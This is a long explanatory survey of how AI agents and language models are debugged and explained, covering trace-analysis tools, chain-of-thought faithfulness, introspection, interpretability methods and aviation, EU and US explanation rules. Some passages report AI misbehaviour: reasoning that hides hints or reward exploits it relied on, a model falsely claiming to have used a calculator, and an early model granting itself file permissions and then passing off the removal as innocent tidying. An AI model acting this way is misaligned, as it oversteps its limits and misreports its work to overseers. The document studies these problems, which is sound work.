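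Yan and colleagues also tested whether corrections to one run improve later ones. VibeTrace turns a user's corrections into written instructions, called skills, that the agent consults in similar tasks. In the meal-planning case, the resulting skill was an instruction to agree on a visual design before building a web page. The researchers collected skills from a coding agent's work on 30 software problems, then tested the agent with those skills on 20 others. The share solved rose from 65% to 68%, an average gain of less than one problem, and the cost fell by about 15%. In this test, a program checked each solution and sent a standard message as feedback, so the result does not show how useful real users' corrections are.

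### Letting software look for the faulty step

A language model might read a million-token trace when people cannot. The TRAIL benchmark (2025) tests how well models locate errors in agent traces. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored only 11% on it. Models have improved greatly since the benchmark appeared, so this score probably understates what current ones can do.

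Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. Who&When, another benchmark, tests whether a method can identify which agent was responsible for a team's failure and which step was the decisive error. A method can get one right and the other wrong. If a planning agent gives a vague instruction and a coding agent misreads it, there may be no single right answer for either the agent or the step.

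Wang and colleagues describe several ways to improve on asking a model to read the trace. Some methods narrow the search first, for instance by listing possible errors and checking each against the whole trace, or by finding the likely region before the exact step. Others train a specialised model on failures with known causes. Developers can create such failures by planting a fault in a run that would otherwise have succeeded, much as researchers plant shortcuts in pictures to test explanations.

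A third approach borrows from debugging ordinary programs. FAMAS runs an agent team on the same task many times and gives each agent and action a suspicion score based on how closely it is associated with failure. The method doesn't require understanding the text. But an action can be common in failed runs because the agent tries it after something has already gone wrong, so a high score doesn't show that the action caused the failure.

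DoVer tests a suspected fault by changing the message, instruction or plan in question, rerunning the rest of the task and checking whether the outcome changes. This applies the but-for test of causation to a real system, and it gives stronger evidence than a model's opinion or a correlation.

A run that succeeds after an edit may still have succeeded by chance. Suppose an agent that failed once would succeed in 30% of new runs from the same step with no changes. One success after an edit is then weak evidence that the edit helped. Five successes in five runs would be convincing, because chance alone would produce them only about once in 400 tries (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). Tools can reduce the variation by replaying the earlier part of the run exactly. SymTrace, which Wang and colleagues also describe, does this by saving snapshots and holding everything before the edit fixed. What the model does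 after the edit can still vary, so a careful engineer needs several runs.

Tools can also look for errors while the agent is working. AgentGUI includes a "manager", a language model that breaks the task into criteria, checks the trace and files against each one and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that had to extract 15 pieces of information from 98 files of an invented patient record. After one audit, completion rose from 44% to 78% with a mid-sized model and from 92% to 98% with the largest. The scoring program checked only whether the 15 output files were present, so the audit may have caught missing work but not incorrect work. The before-and-after comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the manager's comments and how much came from having a second attempt.

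### Patterns across many traces

Engineers can't detect some faults from a single trace. An agent may skip a check in one run by accident, but if it skips the check in most of its failed runs and few of its successful ones, developers have something to fix. Engineers usually form a theory from a handful of failures and seldom have time to test it on the rest.

Insights Generator, developed by Manglik and colleagues at Scale AI, splits this work between language models in different roles. "Scouts" read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. "Investigators" each test one hypothesis on every trace. They extract the relevant feature from each trace and compare groups, such as successes and failures. A coordinating model decides when to stop and writes a report that gives the frequency of each confirmed pattern and cites traces as evidence. The models work on the traces through a data-processing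 program because the traces would not all fit into a model's input.

An agent answering expert-level exam questions gave 112 wrong answers for which it had used the programming language Python. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. The agent had cross-checked its work in 19 of the runs, but none of the checks caught the mistake because they tested whether the calculation was consistent, not whether it suited the question. A log viewer that highlights failed steps would have shown nothing unusual in these runs.

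To find out whether such reports help, Manglik and colleagues recruited professional engineers who build agents. Each received a report on an agent that edits spreadsheets and had 90 minutes to improve the agent program. The unmodified agent passed 27.0% of the test tasks. The versions improved by six engineers using reports from Insights Generator passed 57.4% on average, compared with 43.2% for six engineers using reports from a simpler system of cooperating models. This is better evidence than a comprehension score because it measures how well the agent works. On a harder benchmark of long professional tasks, with eight engineers per group, the unmodified agent passed 19.4%. The average was 20.5% with reports from Insights Generator, a gain of about one and a half tasks out of 144, and 18.4% with reports from the simpler system.

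No group of engineers worked without a report, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement they would have achieved anyway. A second experiment suggests that it could be a lot. An AI coding agent repaired the agent program over several rounds, and one version of the coding agent received neither traces nor a report. That version raised the pass rate on the spreadsheet tasks from between 41% and 44% to 78%. The version with reports from Insights Generator reached 84%, though the two versions tied in one of the two trials. For this coding agent, most of the improvement therefore required neither traces nor a report.

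All the engineers in a group received the same report, so the human study compared individual reports, and another report from the same system might have been better or worse. Manglik and colleagues also asked 12 experts to rate the individual findings in two spreadsheet reports, one from each system, without telling them which system had produced which. The experts often disagreed, and the average ratings were nearly the same, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, even though engineers had got much further with the reports from one of the systems. A team choosing a diagnostic tool would learn more by using it to repair an agent than by asking colleagues to rate its findings.

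## Can a language model be asked why it did something?

An agent's trace usually includes the model's stated reasons for its actions, and an engineer can also ask the model for more. The model's reply may be wrong even about something simple. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their analysis of the network's internal activity showed a different method. One group of components estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

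The reply describes the method of addition taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately as training adjusted the network.

### Four kinds of explanation

When someone asks why a language model did something, an interface can show any of four things.

| What the interface shows | How it arises | How it can miss the cause |
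|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model writes it before answering, and it becomes part of the input for the answer | Part of the computation never appears in the text |
| Summary of the reasoning text | Software condenses the text for the user | The summary can omit the step that mattered |
| Answer given afterwards | The model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply | The reply can be a likely-sounding guess, as with the sum |
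| Reading of internal activity | Researchers translate numbers inside the network into labels or sentences | The translation is approximate and can pick up concepts that had no effect on the answer |

Users of the leading commercial models often can't see the reasoning text, because Anthropic's newer models and those of OpenAI and Google show only a summary. Asking the model for more may not help. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 items designed to elicit it, although it still gave the answers. None of the other models tested did this.

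Researchers often treat a model's reasoning text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used this text, about a quarter also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### The hint experiment

To test whether reasoning text reveals what influenced an answer, researchers plant an influence and check whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they biased the prompts, for instance by making the correct answers in worked examples follow a pattern of position. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning did not mention it. According to the essay *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, this refutes the simple view that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines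 the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the test further in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the change, and they checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. The score is the share of these switches in which the text acknowledged the hint, corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

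They used six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from the user or an expert, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)";
- an earlier answer that the researchers had written in the model's name;
- a black square that marked the same option in the question as it had in ten worked examples;
- invented data about the question that included its answer;
- a piece of grading code that revealed the answer;
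- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their explanations mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

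Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public with the same kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an interface that shows only the answer would hide most of them. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the answers might also omit the hint because they are short.

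Anthropic's documentation for some later models stated that this test had stopped working because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All 30 models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. GPT-5 acknowledged the hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may account for part of the drop.

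All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the study's design. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second try without a hint. Excluding questions that a model ever solved without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. A wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the working, which may be why the text discusses it. The higher rate for wrong hints is somewhat reassuring for people who read reasoning text to catch errors.

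The exact percentages are less certain than these patterns. Redwood's researchers could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. In their tests, R1 followed wrong hints far less often, and its acknowledgement score depended heavily on which model judged the texts. Claude 3 Opus gave a score close to the published one, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same texts much more faithful. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

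Reasoning that omits a hint that influenced the answer is incomplete, but it may still be accurate about the other influences. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Fidelity is low if the stated reasons did not help produce the answer, and some evidence suggests this is common. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave when they reached opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly more when its answer changed than when it stayed the same. If nearly the same reasoning comes before opposite answers, it probably did not decide between them, although a measure of overall similarity could miss one decisive phrase.

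### When the task requires written reasoning

The six hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that reasoning text is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. If a model cannot do a task without the scratchpad, its reasoning about the task should appear there.

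METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with one of 131 clues. The answers were whole numbers, which are harder to guess than multiple-choice options. One clue was an email containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, with a reply explaining that the answer to the problem was the riddle's solution plus four. METR also asked the models to solve each clue without written reasoning. If a model was right at most 1% of the time, METR concluded that it needed written reasoning to solve that clue. Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

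This result depends on a lenient definition. METR would accept a text that said the numbers came from a dream, as long as it worked through the calculation. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. An engineer could therefore use the text to follow the calculation but still be misled about where the numbers came from.

METR also gave another model the problem, the reasoning text and the answer, and tested whether it could detect when the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and raised false alarms in 3.8% of the others. Even for the simplest clues, it caught about 99%. This supports METR's view that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring even when it is not a faithful explanation. But if the first model used a clue in just one run in 1,000, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

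The models ignored many of the clues by default, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues. The tests also used 2025 models, and as models become able to solve harder problems without writing anything down, fewer tasks will give this kind of assurance.

### Asking the model afterwards

When someone asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation can be better than an outsider's guess only if the model has some access to what happened inside it as it answered. Researchers call this access introspection.

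*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) tested for introspection by adding a pattern that represented a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity. The researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. It reported the injection before the concept had influenced its writing, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. But it also described the thought as "overly intense", which the researchers think may be an embellishment prompted by the question.

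Such experiments need control trials, because a model that always reported an injected thought would be right whenever there was one. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials are controls.

Noticing a planted concept is much easier than explaining a decision. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of ordinary behaviour using CHIVE, a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining a program that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returned values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the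 parameter names had misled the model.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on types of prompt absent from the training data. To test whether the improvement came from introspection, they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the models had apparently learned from evidence equally available to an outsider. This does not rule out introspection in larger models, and an earlier study of hints found some advantage for self-prediction.

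Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but made stronger models worse at it. They contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Tracing an answer through the network

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the model has to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and produces "Austin". The researchers build the graph as follows:

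1. They train a set of artificial units, called features, to imitate the network's neurons. Few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. For Haiku, they trained 30 million.
2. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. They add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the total matches the original model.
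3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those with similar meanings.

The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them:

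A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

In the Austin graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Because the features only imitate the model, the graph is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activity in the original model. The model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas features, and it answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones. These experiments are stronger evidence than the graph because they show that the Texas step affects the original model's answer.

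The method can also expose false reasoning text. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to calculate five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that someone had already got 4. Its reasoning text presented the cosine as the result of a calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Without the suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have.

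The graphs leave out a lot. In a smaller test model, the features without error nodes predicted the same next token as the original model on only half the test prompts. Adding error nodes closes this gap, but nobody can interpret them. In one representative graph, features and words from the prompt accounted for 80% of the important inputs to other nodes. The figure was 61% on a stricter measure that requires an unbroken path from the prompt to the output. Removing weak connections typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses a further 20% of the explained behaviour.

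The graphs also do not explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the network draws information from. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Researchers have since extended the method to cover part of what attention does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their original graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

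### Putting internal activity into words

Reading an attribution graph takes practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method that produces sentences instead. It uses two language models. The first receives the list of numbers that represents the network's activity at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and measure success as the share of variance explained:

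FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the original activity)

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model had to use a tool to solve a problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. The ordinary trace could show that the answer differed from the tool's output, but not where the answer came from.

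However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring points in the text. They could check only claims about the text itself, because no one can directly check a description of what the model "suspects" or "intends".

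An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description either. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, researchers began training with deliberately implausible descriptions, such as claims that a baking recipe was about dogs. The system reconstructed the activity almost as well as one trained from plausible descriptions, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two models can evidently develop a code that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads people who read it. It is not yet clear whether this also happens in the larger systems Anthropic uses.

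Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether specific edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with verbal descriptions of that model's internal activity than with the transcript alone, and two other tools for reading internal activity did not help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they presented the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where it was.

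The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal or secret. A planted secret stands out among the active concepts because it has nothing to do with the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already, so researchers learn little by finding it among those concepts.

Tools that read a model's internal activity may still be useful when the model's own account is suspect. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. A verbal reading of its internal activity described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection", and internal patterns associated with concealment were active at the time. The agreement between the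 two readings makes deception more plausible, but they show what the model represented and don't prove why it acted.

### Explaining another system in conversation

A language model can also serve as the interface to another system, such as a route planner or a program that assesses loans. Users can ask questions in everyday language, request simpler wording and follow up on anything unclear. This makes the interface easier to use than fixed commands such as MYCIN's WHY and HOW. It also makes contrastive questions easier to ask, because a driver can name the alternative by typing "Why didn't you stay on the motorway?"

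But the wording can introduce errors into the underlying explanation. If the planner's log contains only an accident report, the language model might add that the motorway is closed, since accidents often close roads. It might also turn a loan applicant's positive attribution score for income into a claim that a higher income would help, which does not follow. And if the applicant asks whether the refusal was because of a missed payment, the model may simply agree, much as models in the hint experiments adopted answers that users suggested.

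Users may not notice these errors, because a guess can be as fluent as a fact from the log. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the language model to correcting the grammar of a filled-in template, as in the SmartEx plug-in, but this gives up most of the flexibility of a conversation.

A less restrictive design would let the language model interpret the question but not generate the answer. If an applicant asked whether a higher income would help, the model would convert the question into a new run of the loan program with a higher income. The interface would show the program's actual output beside the model's sentence so the applicant could compare them. The same approach works when the system being explained is a language model, except that one run is not enough because its responses vary. CHIVE uses 30 responses per prompt in its main tests, and a full investigation costs about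 one or two dollars. That is affordable for an engineer studying a recurring fault, but too slow and expensive for every question in a chat window.

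## What must a system be able to explain to certifiers, regulators and courts?

Unlike engineers, who can decide for themselves which explanations they need, authorities have to specify in advance what a developer must be able to explain, often for systems that nobody has built yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done this in unusual detail. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications sets 19 objectives for explainability. The objectives are not binding, but manufacturers can use them to see what EASA expects to ask for when they apply for approval.

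The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. It distinguishes two audiences for this information. Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators want to see in depth how the system works. End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, need explanations that suit the task they are doing.

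### What engineers and certifiers need

One of EASA's examples is an assistant that recommends the best airport when a flight has to divert. A company seeking approval for it would first list everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise, and then describe what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should help these people connect inputs with outputs, detect bias that remains after training, and establish that the system has no unintended behaviour. A certifier might want evidence that the assistant does not favour an airport just because it appears often in the training data.

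The company must also document the methods it will use to meet these needs. The explanations may be global or local. For networks that process images, EASA mentions finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network, fitting a local surrogate and drawing heat maps. It calls these illustrative and expects research to improve on them. Some heat maps look the same whether or not the network has been trained, but the objective includes no test of fidelity, so a certifier would have to ask for one separately.

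EASA requires evidence beyond explanations, starting with "learning assurance", a planned series of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. It considers explainability impractical without these checks.

Five further objectives cover confidence and operating limits. The system has to indicate how confident it is in its output and check that this confidence stays at the specified level. It must also monitor whether its outputs stay within performance limits and whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions for which the developer has guaranteed performance. The input check covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, because the wind speeds in a series of flights could all be within the limits even if storms were far more common than in the training data. The system must make the monitoring results available for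 recording, and a separate objective covers the recording itself.

A confidence of 60% does not explain why the assistant chose an airport, but these objectives are easier to test than most of the others. A certifier can feed the assistant conditions outside its limits and see whether it reports them, or check whether outputs with a stated confidence of 90% are right about nine times in ten.

### What pilots and controllers need

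For end users, the developer has to decide which outputs need explaining and then design the explanations around five attributes.

- **Clarity:** The user must be able to perceive the explanation correctly and understand it in the context of the task.
- **Relevance:** The user must be able to judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate.
- **Level of abstraction:** The amount of detail must suit the user, the task and the situation.
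- **Timing:** The explanation must arrive when it is useful, and the user must be able to request more.
- **Validity:** The developer must ensure that the explanation is valid.

A relevant explanation leaves out facts that don't help the user, even if they are true. If the assistant recommends the second-nearest airport, the crew can judge the advice from a crosswind figure for the nearest one, but not from a list of activated neurons. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the circumstances it considered, any trade-off between safety and cost, or the source of its data. The source can matter because two pilots who rely on different weather data may disagree without realising why.

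EASA recognises that a long explanation takes effort to process and can slow people down in an emergency, while a very short one may leave them without enough understanding. The developer can set the level of detail in advance, let the user choose it, or have the system adapt it within fixed limits. EASA also allows for less detail when users trust the system. This is risky because people who trust the system too much may be the least likely to see the information that would correct them.

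When a system should explain an action depends on the action's consequences. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, it should notify the crew beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may be more useful afterwards. Some explaining happens before the flight, since pilots who have learned how a system works can often infer the reason for an action themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

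Two more objectives require that crews be trained in what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions, and that they receive warnings about unsafe conditions in time to act.

The paper suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for validity. This gap is serious because validity is the attribute closest to fidelity. An assistant could give the crew a brief, timely and relevant reason that had nothing to do with how it chose the airport.

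### How the need changes with autonomy

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, people make and carry out the decisions. At Level 2, the system can act by itself, but under full human oversight. At Level 3, it has full authority, and people monitor it remotely or not at all.

| Level | EASA's example | What end users need |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improved display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit design |
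| 1B | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to judge the proposal |
| 2A | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the system has decided or done |
| 2B | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Explanations that support discussion and negotiation |
| 3A | Ground operator in charge of several drones | Enough to know when to override the system |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

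The need for explanations during operation therefore grows with autonomy, then disappears at the last level. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, and how much they need depends mainly on how dangerous a failure would be. A fully autonomous aircraft would have nobody on board to ask it a question, but an authority would still have to approve it.

Even a very good explanation cannot secure approval for every use. Aviation authorities assign equipment an assurance level according to the consequences of failure. EASA does not currently accept machine learning in components at the two most critical levels for aircraft systems. It accepts unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only at a low level of criticality. EASA also acknowledges that people may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case the developer has to reduce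 the remaining risk in other ways.

### From guidance to aviation rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning this guidance into rules with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the requirements to the safety impact. The proposal also limits how critical AI systems may be at first. These features and the emphasis on explainability for operators continue the concept paper's approach.

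The proposal differs from the concept paper mainly in legal form, because it would create one framework for every area of aviation where the paper offered provisional guidance. It would also forbid safety-related systems to learn while in service, so developers would have to train updates offline and document them. This helps explanation, because an account of how a system behaves stays accurate for longer if the system does not change between flights.

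The framework still needs a link to existing aviation regulations, which EASA intended to supply in a second proposal. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. It had apparently not appeared by September, since EASA's (2026) conference paper on its recent work lists only the first proposal. The paper also lists a draft third issue of the concept paper, published in June. When EASA (2026) opened that draft for comment, it announced that the draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, including reinforcement learning.

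The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA's approach allows some of them in less critical roles if testing, monitoring and human oversight make up for what the explanations cannot show.

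### Grading transparency for each group

EASA's objectives describe what a developer should provide but include no scale for comparing systems. IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard for all kinds of autonomous systems, defines a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). A system gets a separate grade for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

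For users, the grades correspond to functions that a tester can look for. A car that sometimes stops at roadworks could earn them as follows:

1. It comes with a manual that explains its general behaviour, with example situations.
2. It comes with interactive training, in which the driver can rehearse such situations.
3. The driver can ask why it has just stopped and receive a brief, immediate answer.
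4. The driver can ask what it would do in another situation, such as with no emergency vehicle waiting.
5. It explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the driver's needs and circumstances.

A car with a "why" button but no way to ask hypothetical questions would get a 3 for users. It could still get a 0 for investigators if it kept no record of its journey. The grades are separate so that a pleasant display doesn't hide poor support for experts.

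Under the standard, each project decides which grade is appropriate. A project can set target grades before building a system, or assess an existing one. The grades mostly describe what kind of explanation is available. A tester can easily confirm that the "why" button works, but needs the methods for checking fidelity to find out whether its answers are true.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, and others are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. The law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

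Article 13 sets out what the provider must tell the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that describe its purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The bank is therefore entitled to help interpreting a score, but the article does not clearly require the software to produce a reason for every applicant.

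Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer, such as a bank, bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank has to answer, even though the company that supplied the software may know far more about the model. If the instructions that company supplied under Article 13 are poor, the bank may not be able to explain much.

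In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI shortly before they were due to apply. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the exemption covers a whole type and model. A provider can therefore keep selling new copies of an unchanged system without meeting the new requirements.

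The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so formally the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. A rejected borrower probably cannot use it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk for this purpose do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is also worded broadly enough to cover deployers' duties under Article 86. A court could disagree, but for now data-protection law gives people a firmer basis for their claims.

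The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft. Under EU law, the authorities must instead take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and EASA's proposal is part of that work. Article 86 would not help a passenger anyway, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III.

### What a refused customer may be told

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

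The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court ruled in February 2025 that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because people need it to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

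The judgment therefore requires an explanation that is accurate and that the customer can understand. A general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough because it does not describe how the agency used her data. The algorithm itself might be a perfectly accurate explanation, but she could not understand it.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, an agency could tell a customer that she would have passed with two more years at her current address. The Court did not require this form, and one such statement might leave out other data that affected the result. But a company can explain a decision this way without publishing its model.

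Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the Court held that they cannot decide this themselves. A company that objects must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

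An explanation system may have to produce two accounts of the same decision, a short one for the customer and a fuller one for the authority. Both must come from the same version of the model and data, and an audit log like the one planned in X-SYS could help prove this.

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, a limit that Article 86 lacks. A company cannot avoid the right merely by buying the score from someone else. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. But if an employee considers the score alongside other evidence and makes a real choice, the customer may have to wait for Article 86 to take effect.

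### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit is much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. They must also describe factors that the lender actually considered. These requirements apply even when the lender uses a model that is too complicated to explain.

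The official commentary on the rule says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points system to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. The choice of average can change which reasons the lender gives, as this invented example shows.

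| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 18 | 8 |
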